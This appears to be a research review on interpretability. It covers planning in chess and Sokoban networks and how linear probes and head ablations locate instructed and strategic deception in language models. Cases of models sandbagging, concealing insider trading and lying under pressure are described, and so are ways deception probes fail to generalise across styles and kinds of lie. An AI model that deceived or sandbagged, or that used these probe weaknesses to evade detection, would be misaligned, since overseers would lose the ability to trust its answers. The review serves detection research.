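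Given the landing square of the first move, a probe also predicted that of the third with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in hard puzzles, but it does not show how often Leela does so in ordinary positions. The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, and the effects were weaker when the reply landed elsewhere.

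### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves, but even on the seventh they did better than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square also affected the first move in most types of puzzle.

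The size of these effects depended heavily on the position. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. Head 12 in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect. Head 12 was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in layer 12 was more active in lines that did not. Studying only checkmates would therefore give an incomplete map of look-ahead, even for this one network.

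Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela was almost evenly divided between two good lines. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other. One would expect this if the network evaluated both lines, though Cruz accepts that sophisticated pattern matching could produce the same results.

### Winning moves that the last layers discard

Leela can find a winning move and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to the same network to read its top-ranked move after every layer. They then had the versions of the network that stop at each layer play each other. The table gives Elo ratings for some of these versions, with higher numbers meaning stronger play.

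| Read after layer | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (final output) | 2,268 |

Most of the visible improvement comes in the last three layers, though the lens may again understate what earlier layers represent.

The researchers collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. A puzzle qualified only if the network also continued the winning line correctly once the first move had been made for it. The earlier tests gave similar results on these puzzles as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square still mattered, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the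 final feed-forward block overturned it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Steering it at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered the solutions to 71.7% of these puzzles. But on a broader set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. The steering therefore probably encourages attacking moves in general, as well as undoing the late override.

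The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Leela learns to imitate the results of a search program. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average. Leela's preference for safe moves probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where the safe move is wrong. A lie detector that looked only for mismatches between internal activity and output would flag Leela even though it is not deceiving anyone.

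### Plans in every layer

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network for such tasks, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The most studied version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. The last layer feeds back into the first, and the network keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learns by trial and error from rewards, with no built-in search or model of the game.

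In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The probes worked about equally well at all three layers. Making the agent wait for five moves gave it 15 extra passes through the layers, and the decoded plan became more accurate over those passes.

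They also tested whether the agent used these plans, in levels designed with a short and a long route. Adding the probes' directions to the network's state made the agent walk the long way in 90–99% of attempts, whichever layer they changed. The same method made it push a box the long way in 56% of attempts at the first layer, 73% at the second and 81% at the third. Random directions worked in at most 34% of attempts. The later layers therefore had more influence over how the agent pushed boxes, although the plan was about equally readable in all three.

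In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance on standard hard levels. The agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, despite a penalty for every step. The decoded plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

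### How a plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and each of these 32 grids of numbers is a channel. In many channels, a high value on a square means that a box there should go in a particular direction, such as right. The network builds a route in four ways:

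- It marks the first squares of a route next to boxes and targets.
- It extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
- Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
- When two routes disagree about the next push from a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

If a corridor has a box on square 1 and a target on square 6, the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5. In a simplified version of the network, each pass extends the plan by one square from each end.

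| Pass | Squares marked "push right" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The planned push from square 3 is missing after pass 1 and present after pass 2, in the same layer and with the same weights. To locate it, an investigator therefore needs to know the square, the pass and the move in the game as well as the layer. Ablating the layer would disrupt every step of the plan at once.

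To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that different channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing it from the 59 channels that carry routes cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing it from the other 37 cut the rate by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the route channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different starting points.

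Training penalised every step, and the agent tends to choose shorter routes, but this preference has no channel of its own. The route channels do not represent a route's length. The agent usually chooses the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. Probing these channels for a "prefer short routes" variable could therefore find nothing, even though the preference affects behaviour.

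The researchers call the network a "mesa-optimizer", meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They were more cautious in their 2024 paper, where they found that the agent uses a plan but saw no sign that the network compares the predicted value of several complete plans. The later evidence of competing routes comes closer to showing such a comparison, but whether it does depends on whether suppression between routes counts as evaluating them.

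### Time instead of depth

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, tested how many layers a Sokoban agent needs if it can carry its internal state from move to move. They varied the number of layers while holding computation per move roughly constant. Agents that carried their state forward performed best with two to four layers. Agents that did not carry it forward performed worse and benefited from more layers, and with the largest computing budget they were still improving at 16.

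Probes showed that a four-layer agent began with a more complete plan than a two-layer agent, but that the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves. The two agents played almost equally well. Planning that one network does in its third and fourth layers can therefore happen a few moves later in a shallower network.

A network can also repeat computation within a single move. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that applies one transformer block up to 16 times and stops when its choice of move settles. It has no memory between moves. The researchers trained probes on the agent's activations after different numbers of loops to predict pushes in the best solution.

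| Push to predict | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 50% | 75% |
| Fourth | 30% | 45% |
| Sixteenth | 27% | 30% |

Further loops mainly improved the near-term part of the plan. In levels that the agent solved, it used about six loops when one push remained and more than ten when 19 remained, so when it finished depended on the difficulty of the position. These results come from readouts, without interventions. The probes also predicted the solver's best moves, which may differ from the agent's own plan.

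Networks can plan without repeated layers. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with an ordinary stack of layers, and Leela looks ahead in a single forward pass.

### From games to text

Training that rewards planning seems to produce plans that are easier to find. Researchers can read the Sokoban agent's pushes 50 steps ahead and redirect them, while most open language models show little sign of using a planned rhyme at the newline. Leela is trained to reproduce the results of a search in one pass, whereas training on text rewards looking ahead only when later words constrain earlier ones.

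Games also provide convenient places to store a plan. The square where a rook will land is already a token in Leela's input, so the network can represent the future move there. A language model has no token yet for a word it hasn't written, so it must keep any information about that word at an existing token.

Othello-GPT is closer to a language model. Its creators trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from written sequences of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover the whole board, and that editing this internal board changed the predictions to moves that were legal on the edited board. Training on sequences can thus produce an internal state that the model uses. But this state describes the present position, and the survey treats the evidence for planning in text-trained models as limited.

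The results on repetition may carry over to language models better than those on depth. An ordinary language model also repeats its whole stack of layers, once for every token, and some newer models repeat layers within a token too. In small language models trained on about a billion tokens, Anokhin and colleagues found that two layers with a carried state predicted text about as well as 16 without one. They did not look for plans, but a language model could likewise build one over many tokens, with each step at a similar depth. An investigator who averaged activity over the whole response would lose the order in which the plan developed.

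## At which layers can deception be read?

Researchers have detected signs of deception at nearly every depth of a language model. The layer where detection works best varies between studies, largely because researchers label different things as deception, such as an argument for a wrong answer, an instruction to lie or training on false statements. A probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another, and moving it to a different layer rarely fixes this.

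### Peaks in the middle layers

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for either the right answer or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They labelled the arguments for wrong answers deceptive and trained a linear probe at each layer on the argument's last token. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then fell slightly. The peak was higher in larger models. Probes did no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but reached 70–80% on the largest ordinary models and over 90% on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

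This shape fits the stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, since a model has to work out what an argument means before it can represent the argument as false. But the model was instructed to lie, and Boxo and colleagues accept that their prompts may not produce true deception. The probe may only be detecting bad arguments. One could check this by having the model read arguments that somebody else wrote. If the probe worked equally well on those, it would be detecting falsehood in the text.

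Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found the main change somewhat earlier. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under honest instructions, dishonest instructions, and neutral instructions that didn't mention honesty. They then compared the average activity of sparse features under the three instructions. In Llama, the difference between the honest and dishonest instructions grew from about layer 10 of 32 and peaked at layer 16. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 21 of 42. Feature activity under the honest and neutral instructions was similar throughout.

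Some of this difference probably comes from the wording of the prompt. The dishonest instruction contains words such as "dishonest" and "deceptive", which will change some features whether or not the model then lies. Gemma still judged 44% of negated statements correctly under this instruction, so comparing the trials where it lied with those where it did not would separate the effect of lying from the effect of the prompt. Long and colleagues averaged over all the trials instead.

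They also trained probes, which worked best at layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. These probes predicted whether the model would answer "True" or "False", not whether it was lying, so their best layers are not evidence of where deception can be read. Tiwari and colleagues also showed, at the neighbouring layer of Gemma, that being able to read an answer is not enough to identify what produces it.

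### Near-perfect probes in the first layers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a very different profile. She fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, training one further on a small dataset of correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. She then used a probe to distinguish the activity of the two copies. Its AUROC reached 1.000 at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and layer 3 in Gemma-2-9B. It peaked late only in the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, at 0.9997 in layer 23. Before fine-tuning, the best layers scored only 0.72 to 0.84.

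The probe separates the honest and dishonest networks almost perfectly from the first layers, but this may reflect fine-tuning rather than dishonesty, because fine-tuning also changes a network's activity in ways unrelated to honesty. Zolfaghari checked this by fine-tuning two more copies of each model on random data that had nothing to do with honesty. A probe could tell these copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards, so a near-perfect score in the first layers is to be expected for any two fine-tuned copies.

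Zolfaghari argues that the dishonesty signal is largely separate from this trace of training because the directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the trace could lie in a different direction for each pair of copies.

When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, and she concludes that the probe depended on surface wording. But she had lost the original computing environment, so the copies in this test may have been trained with different settings, and a probe tuned to the differences between one pair of copies would fail on another pair. On either explanation, the probe did not read a general representation of dishonesty. A stronger design would train many honest and dishonest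 copies and test the probe on copies left out of its training. Zolfaghari also does not claim that the dishonest copies still represented the right answers, which deception would require.

### One method, four different peaks

The best layer can differ between models even when the method stays the same. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3. In the main dataset, a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. Probes scored at least 0.998 in every model. According to a third-party summary, the best layer ranged from less than a third of the way through the network to the second-last layer. With scores this close to 1.0, the ranking of layers may be mostly noise.

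According to the summary, the model still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases. A probe that scores 0.998 despite this must be detecting whether the model was told to lie more than whether it actually lied.

The table converts the four profiles to relative depth. For Long and colleagues, it gives the peak difference in sparse features.

| Study | What makes a case "deceptive" | Token position | Best depth |
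|---|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | It argues for a wrong answer | Last token of the argument | About 67% |
| Long and colleagues | The prompt asks for a dishonest judgement | Last token before the answer | 50% in both models |
| Zolfaghari | The model learned from wrong answers | Average over the text | 3–8% in four models, 96% in the fifth |
| Kumar | The system prompt asks for false answers | Last token of the response | 31%, 97%, 48% and 44%, from the smallest model to the largest |

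None of these cases is strategic deception. In three of the studies, the falsehood was requested in a prompt, and in the other, training produced it directly.

### Four kinds of lie at two depths

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a deeper layer is better for lies that a probe has not met before. They trained probes on the activity of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using 1,000 examples from a dataset of truthful and fabricated replies. They then applied the probes to four situations from an existing benchmark:

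- In Convincing Game, the prompt tells the model to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In Gender Secret, earlier training has taught the model the user's gender and told it to keep this secret. It lies by denying that it knows.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model answers multiple-choice questions in a harmful context, such as helping to create a bioweapon. It lies by picking an answer that contradicts what it had shown it believed.
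- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, it denies knowing how to do something hazardous when it does know.

The researchers compared a layer at 20% of the model's depth, the benchmark's usual choice, with one at 66%, near the peak that Boxo and colleagues found. The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary linear probe. For the ceilings, the researchers trained new probes on half of each test set and scored them on the other half.

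| Kind of lie | Probe at 20% | Probe at 66% | Ceiling at 20% | Ceiling at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two kinds of lie, worse for the third and no different for the fourth. Averaged over all four, the probe scored 0.485 at 20% of the network's depth and 0.46 at 66%, so probing at either depth would not have helped an investigator who did not know which kind of lie to expect.

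An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scored the honest answer above the deceptive one in 87% of pairs, so the information is still present. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87. But an investigator would need labelled examples of the new lies to know that the scores needed reversing, and the same reversal would reduce the AUROC on Convincing Game from 0.84 to 0.16.

A layer with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose honest answers are at (0, 0) and the lies in the training data are at (2, 1). The second coordinate is noisier, so the probe learns to use only the first. Now suppose that denials of hazardous knowledge are at (−1, 1). The probe scores the denials −1 and the honest answers 0, so it ranks every denial as less deceptive than the honest answers. A new probe trained on the denials could separate them from honest answers at the same layer. A probe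 that used only the second coordinate could detect both kinds of lie.

In the results from Moustafa and colleagues, the probe's AUROC on Harm-Pressure Choice is 0.64 at the earlier layer and 0.31 at the deeper one. Reversing the scores at the deeper layer would give 0.69, slightly better than at the earlier layer, and the ceiling is higher there too. The deeper layer therefore seems to keep the information in a direction that the probe misreads. For Harm-Pressure Choice, this counts against their suggestion that deeper layers may remove the surface cues that help with the harm-pressure lies.

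They also propose that the model represents a fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may instead have learned something that accompanies fabrication, such as confident assertion. In the Knowledge Report test, the lies are denials and the honest answers assert knowledge, so a probe that detects assertion would also rank the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

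The ceilings should be interpreted with some caution because they were measured at a different token position. The researchers asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No" and probed the activity that followed. High ceilings therefore show that a probe can distinguish lies from honest answers after this question, but a probe on the original answer might perform worse. Probes trained within one dataset can also rely on cues specific to that dataset.

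Moustafa and colleagues also varied the type of lie in the training data. For Convincing Game, exaggerations worked best at 20% of depth and fabrications at 66%. For Harm-Pressure Choice, fabrications worked best at the earlier layer and omissions at the deeper one. A mixture of all three was never the best. With only two depths and no significance tests, small differences mean little, but the large drop on Harm-Pressure Choice recurred with most of the probe types they tried.

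### Strong results that do not transfer

The best-known success in reading strategic deception comes from an early layer. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The experimenter instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplies the same factual statement as its response in both cases. The probe learns to identify which instruction preceded the statement. It is not given the last five tokens, so it cannot rely on whether the finished statement is true.

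Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested this kind of probe on situations such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. The probe was trained on simple statements, so it had transferred to more complicated deception. But it sometimes flagged honest responses, and later work found that such probes often react to fiction and role-play. The brain predictor that confused lying with selfishness had a similar fault.

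A test in August 2026 on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, produced much worse results at the same relative depth. It used three of the earlier study's datasets, which covered role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. Probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 on average when trained and tested on the same dataset, but the mean across 30 transfers from one dataset to another was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging scored only 0.157 to 0.273, so in all five models they ranked honest responses above deceptive ones.

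This does not refute the result for the 70-billion-parameter model, because the new probes were trained on different data. The small models also did not produce the lies but processed responses written by the large model, so they had no aim of their own to deceive. The datasets differ in format too, since the role-playing dataset consists of free conversation and the sandbagging dataset consists of multiple-choice answers.

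Token position also had a large effect. In a follow-up on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the role-playing probe scored 0.221 on sandbagging when activity was averaged over the whole response. A probe trained and tested on only the last four tokens scored 0.577 at the same layer. Neither is a useful detector, but an investigator who varied only the layer would have missed this difference.

### The wrong layer or the wrong direction?

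Two kinds of lie might be readable at different layers, or at the same layer but along different directions. Kumar separated these explanations in the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters by comparing three tests:

1. Train a probe on one kind of lie, at the layer where that kind is easiest to read, and test it on another kind.
2. Apply the same weights at the layer where the second kind is easiest to read.
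3. Train a new probe on the first kind of lie at that second layer.

If the choice of layer were the problem, the score should be much higher in the last test than in the first. According to the summary of Kumar's paper, it instead fell by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 0.028 in the larger one. Kumar concludes that the failure is geometric, meaning the two kinds of lie differ from honesty along different directions. The result rules out a simple mismatch between the two best layers, but the two kinds could still share a direction at a third layer, even if neither is easiest to read there.

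In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a shared direction within layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, which earlier research had found best for transfer between datasets. They trained a probe on role-playing and tested it on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. It did fairly well on one of the insider-trading datasets, scoring 0.874, and worse on the other two datasets.

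They then broke the training activity into principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and kept the first 100. They added these to the probe one at a time, choosing whichever most improved its score on labelled examples of the new kind of lie. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. With 8 to 15 components, it scored nearly as well as a probe trained on the new lies.

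| Probe at layer 15 | Insider trading (report) | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activity | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with labelled examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new kind of lie | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search needs labelled examples of the lies it is supposed to catch, so it shows what is possible but is not a working detector. In a more practical version, the researchers showed a language model the training examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it to rate how general the contrast seemed. Keeping just the 19 components with the top rating closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The components with the most weight in the original probe transferred no better than the whole probe. They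 seem to reflect features of the role-playing data, as the first coordinate does in the example above.

The layer may still matter somewhat. The August test and Yoo and Skapars's test used the same model, and both measured transfer from role-playing to sandbagging. The August test probed at 27.5% of depth and scored 0.157, while Yoo and Skapars probed at 47% and scored 0.606. But the two tests also prepared their data differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in scores comes from depth. Running both procedures at every layer would separate the effect of depth from that of data preparation.

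### How many directions encode deception?

Boxo and colleagues counted directions by erasing them. They trained a probe, removed the direction it used from every vector, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, each removal is

h′ = h − (h · w) × w

Here h is the original vector, and h′ is h with its component along w removed. The procedure found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter model, and nearly 100 in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 14-billion-parameter ordinary one.

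The count of 100 directions is better understood as a measure of how hard the signal is to erase than as a count of representations, because these are not 100 separate representations of deception. In the example with two coordinates, honest answers are at (0, 0) and the training lies are at (2, 1). The first probe uses the first coordinate. After that coordinate is removed, lies and honest answers still differ by 1 in the second, so a second probe succeeds. The procedure counts two directions even if a single variable moved both coordinates. Deleting one "deception direction" from a large model would therefore leave plenty of signal for another probe to find.

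One well-chosen direction is enough to detect deception within a dataset, but it is difficult to find one that also works on other datasets. Kumar's ordinary linear probe, which uses just one direction, scored at least 0.998. Kumar makes another argument against a single direction, based on a probe restricted to the first principal component. That probe scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more components recovered most of the signal. But the first principal component is only the direction in which activity varies most, which may have little to do with honesty.

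Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and compared their scores on the same responses. The probes fell into a few groups. Those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave very similar scores. Those for concealment, partial truths and overt lies formed a looser group, and the probe for counterfeiting did not match any other. This suggests that the 16 types share a handful of directions. Erasure gave a much higher count, but the two results are compatible because there could be many weaker directions besides the one that a group of similar probes picks up.

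### Why prompts mattered more than layers

Natarajan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of layer matters. They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of four settings and calculated how much of the variation in performance each setting explained.

| Setting | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of honest and deceptive system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
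| Set of facts in the training data | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Which tokens to average | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The prompts have a large effect. On one set of lies told under pressure, a probe built from the standard prompts scored 0.374, while one built from prompts about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 at the same layer. Averaged over ten datasets, the standard probe scored 0.689, the best single probe 0.721, and the best probe for each dataset 0.797. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% expected by chance.

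In Gemma, the small figure for layers is based on only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, which lie between 48% and 74% of depth. Boxo and colleagues' profile is high throughout that range, so one would expect little variation among these layers. Including layer 2 would almost certainly have raised the percentage. The prompts, in contrast, came from 57 pairs, some of which were controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. A setting explains more variation when an experimenter varies it more widely. The comparison supports choosing prompts carefully once a probe is somewhere in the middle or later layers, but it does not show that any layer would do.

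Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. One of their examples suggests that the standard probe may instead react to a situation that calls for a lie, even if the model doesn't lie. They told a model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing, protect the company's reputation and play down certain facts. An executive then asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two fatal crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the standard probe still flagged the response as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. The standard probe might likewise flag the salesperson in the vacuum-cleaner example for admitting that the battery lasts twenty minutes.

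### Best for what?

The best layer for reading deception depends on the signal, the model and the token. The best available evidence suggests that whether an argument defends a wrong answer is easiest to read about two-thirds of the way through the layers. An instruction to lie changes features most around the middle layers, although probes can read it well from a wide range of layers. The first few layers are enough to tell two fine-tuned copies of a model apart, but this helps only someone who already has both copies.

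No study has found a single best layer for detecting deception in general. A middle layer is a reasonable starting point, because several signals related to lying are readable there and Yoo and Skapars found components that transfer between datasets. Choosing the training examples deserves more effort than searching for a layer. Kumar's probes failed when the model wrote in styles such as slang or poetry, but after training on some styles they scored about 0.98 on others. Variety alone may not be enough, since Moustafa and colleagues gained nothing by mixing fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. An investigator can choose the layer and the training data together by leaving one kind of lie out of training and checking which combination still detects it.

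## Which layers cause a lie?

Experimenters can change a few of a language model's attention heads and make it answer honestly even when it has been told to lie. In the best-studied model, the layers that most affect whether it lies come before the ones where the lie is most visible. Nobody has traced a strategic lie through the layers in the same detail. When a model reasons in writing, the sentence where it starts to deceive may be easier to find than the layer responsible.

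### Five layers in Llama 2

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) describes an early search for these layers in Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. The researchers asked the model whether simple statements were true or false. They used only statements that a smaller version of the model judged correctly with high confidence, so a wrong answer was unlikely to be an honest mistake. With the prompts that worked best at making the model lie, its accuracy fell below 5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have used the correct answer to choose the wrong one.

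The researchers then patched attention activity from a run with an honest prompt into a run with a lying prompt, five neighbouring layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the patch on these layers, leaving out one head at a time, and kept the 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only these 46, which are 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83%. This is better than patching all 320 heads in the five layers, perhaps because some of the others counteract the correction.

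Campbell and colleagues chose the 46 heads using 50 statements about science and one pair of prompts. With the same prompts, patching these heads gave 64% to 72% accuracy on statements about animals, cities and companies, but only 40% on inventions and 46% on chemical elements. The model also did worse on those two topics than on the others when it had an honest prompt (81% and 65%). These heads matter for many instructed lies, but they don't fully control all of them.

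Probe results suggest that these layers reverse a truth value the model has already worked out. Campbell and colleagues trained probes to recognise true statements under the honest prompt and tested them under the lying prompt. Some probes in the early and middle layers were still about 90% accurate. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell well below chance, in some cases to 10%, because they classified most true statements as false.

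### One lie, step by step

Huan and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each, produces lies when instructed to. In their main example, they prompt the model for a one-word lie about the capital of Australia. After the question, chat software adds a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These tokens are the same for every question and have no content of their own.

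The logit lens gave the first hint that the model uses the template tokens when it lies. At the question mark, the late layers favoured the true answer, "Canberra". At one of the template tokens they favoured wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and at the last token before the reply they favoured "Melbourne". But the lens also shows early versions of the answer when the model is honest, so Huan and colleagues tested the role of the template tokens by switching off parts of the network on 200 prompts.

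| Token position | What they switched off | Layers where this disrupted lying most |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens | Feed-forward blocks | 1–15 |
| Template tokens | Attention to the subject ("Australia") | Around 10 |
| Template tokens | Attention to the intent ("lie", "deceive") | Around 11–12 |
| Last token before the reply | Attention | Around 13 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that the template tokens act as a scratchpad. Attention brings the subject and the intent to these tokens, the feed-forward blocks help combine the two, and the last token draws on the result. Switching off the same parts at the template tokens had little effect when the model answered honestly.

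The order of the two middle rows is uncertain. For the interventions at the template tokens, the experimenters disabled five neighbouring layers at once and recorded the result under the middle layer. A window centred on layer 10 covers layers 8 to 12, and one centred on layer 11 covers layers 9 to 13, so the method cannot reliably show that the subject arrives before the intent.

Huan and colleagues measured the damage with a "liar score". A second language model compared each answer with the truth and gave 0 for a correct answer, 3 for gibberish, 6 for an unconvincing lie and 9 for a convincing lie. A lower average could mean that the ablation had broken the model rather than made it truthful. For example, if half the answers stayed convincing lies and the other half became gibberish, the average would be 6, the same as if every answer were an unconvincing lie. Huan and colleagues checked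 for this and found that disabling the feed-forward blocks did make the model tell the truth.

They also looked for the smallest set of heads that lying depends on. There are more than 10^27 ways to choose 12 heads out of 1,024, so they searched greedily. They first found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head whose removal reduced it most once the first was gone, and so on. They used questions that the model answered wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Removing the 12 heads found this way reduced wrong answers under the lying prompt to about the ordinary error rate.

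These heads might not be specific to lying. If they carry the word "lie" to the template tokens, removing them would make the model answer as if it had never received the instruction. Honest answers are a weak control for this because they do not require the model to change its answer. A better control would be an instruction that changes the answer without deceiving anyone, such as asking for the capital of a neighbouring country.

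### Reversing an answer

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied the same model and included a task that comes close to this control. At each layer, they calculated one truth direction for honest prompts and another for lying prompts, each pointing from the average vector for false statements to the average for true ones. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate at about layer 9 and were almost opposite by the later layers. In two dimensions, this would look like the honest direction staying at (1, 0) while the lying direction turned from (1, 0) through (0, 1) to (−1, 0).

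An earlier forum post, *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence*, describes a similar reversal in Llama-2-7B between layers 13 and 19. It reports the same pattern across four model families. But in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, the two directions stayed almost parallel, and the model failed to lie when told to.

In the control task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other, and the model must say whether an object on Alice's left is on Bob's left or right. The left-right direction rotated about as far as the truth direction had, with average scores of 1.40 and 1.45 on a scale where 2 is a complete reversal. Since nobody lies in this task, the rotation is probably a general way of adapting an answer to the prompt.

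The rotation score can overstate rotation, because it is the largest drop in similarity between any early layer and any late one, and noise alone will produce some drop. The comparison between questions the model reliably got right and ones it reliably got wrong was meant to show no rotation, but it scored 0.88. Yang and colleagues also count sycophancy, in which the model agrees with a user's mistake, as an example of rotation. It scored 1.16, which was no higher than expected with the true and false labels shuffled (p = 0.63).

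They then patched average activity from lying runs into honest runs, one head at a time. Most heads had little or no effect, and the most influential were concentrated in layers 13 to 15. Patching the top heads together pushed the model towards the false answer and rotated the truth direction, while patching random heads did almost nothing. The same heads affect both the lie and the rotation, but this doesn't prove that the rotation causes the lie.

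Huan and colleagues stopped Llama-3.1-8B from lying by removing activity, while Yang and colleagues induced lies in the same model by inserting it. Both groups found influential heads in layers 13 and 15. Because their interventions were opposite, this agreement is good evidence that this part of the network matters for instructed lies.

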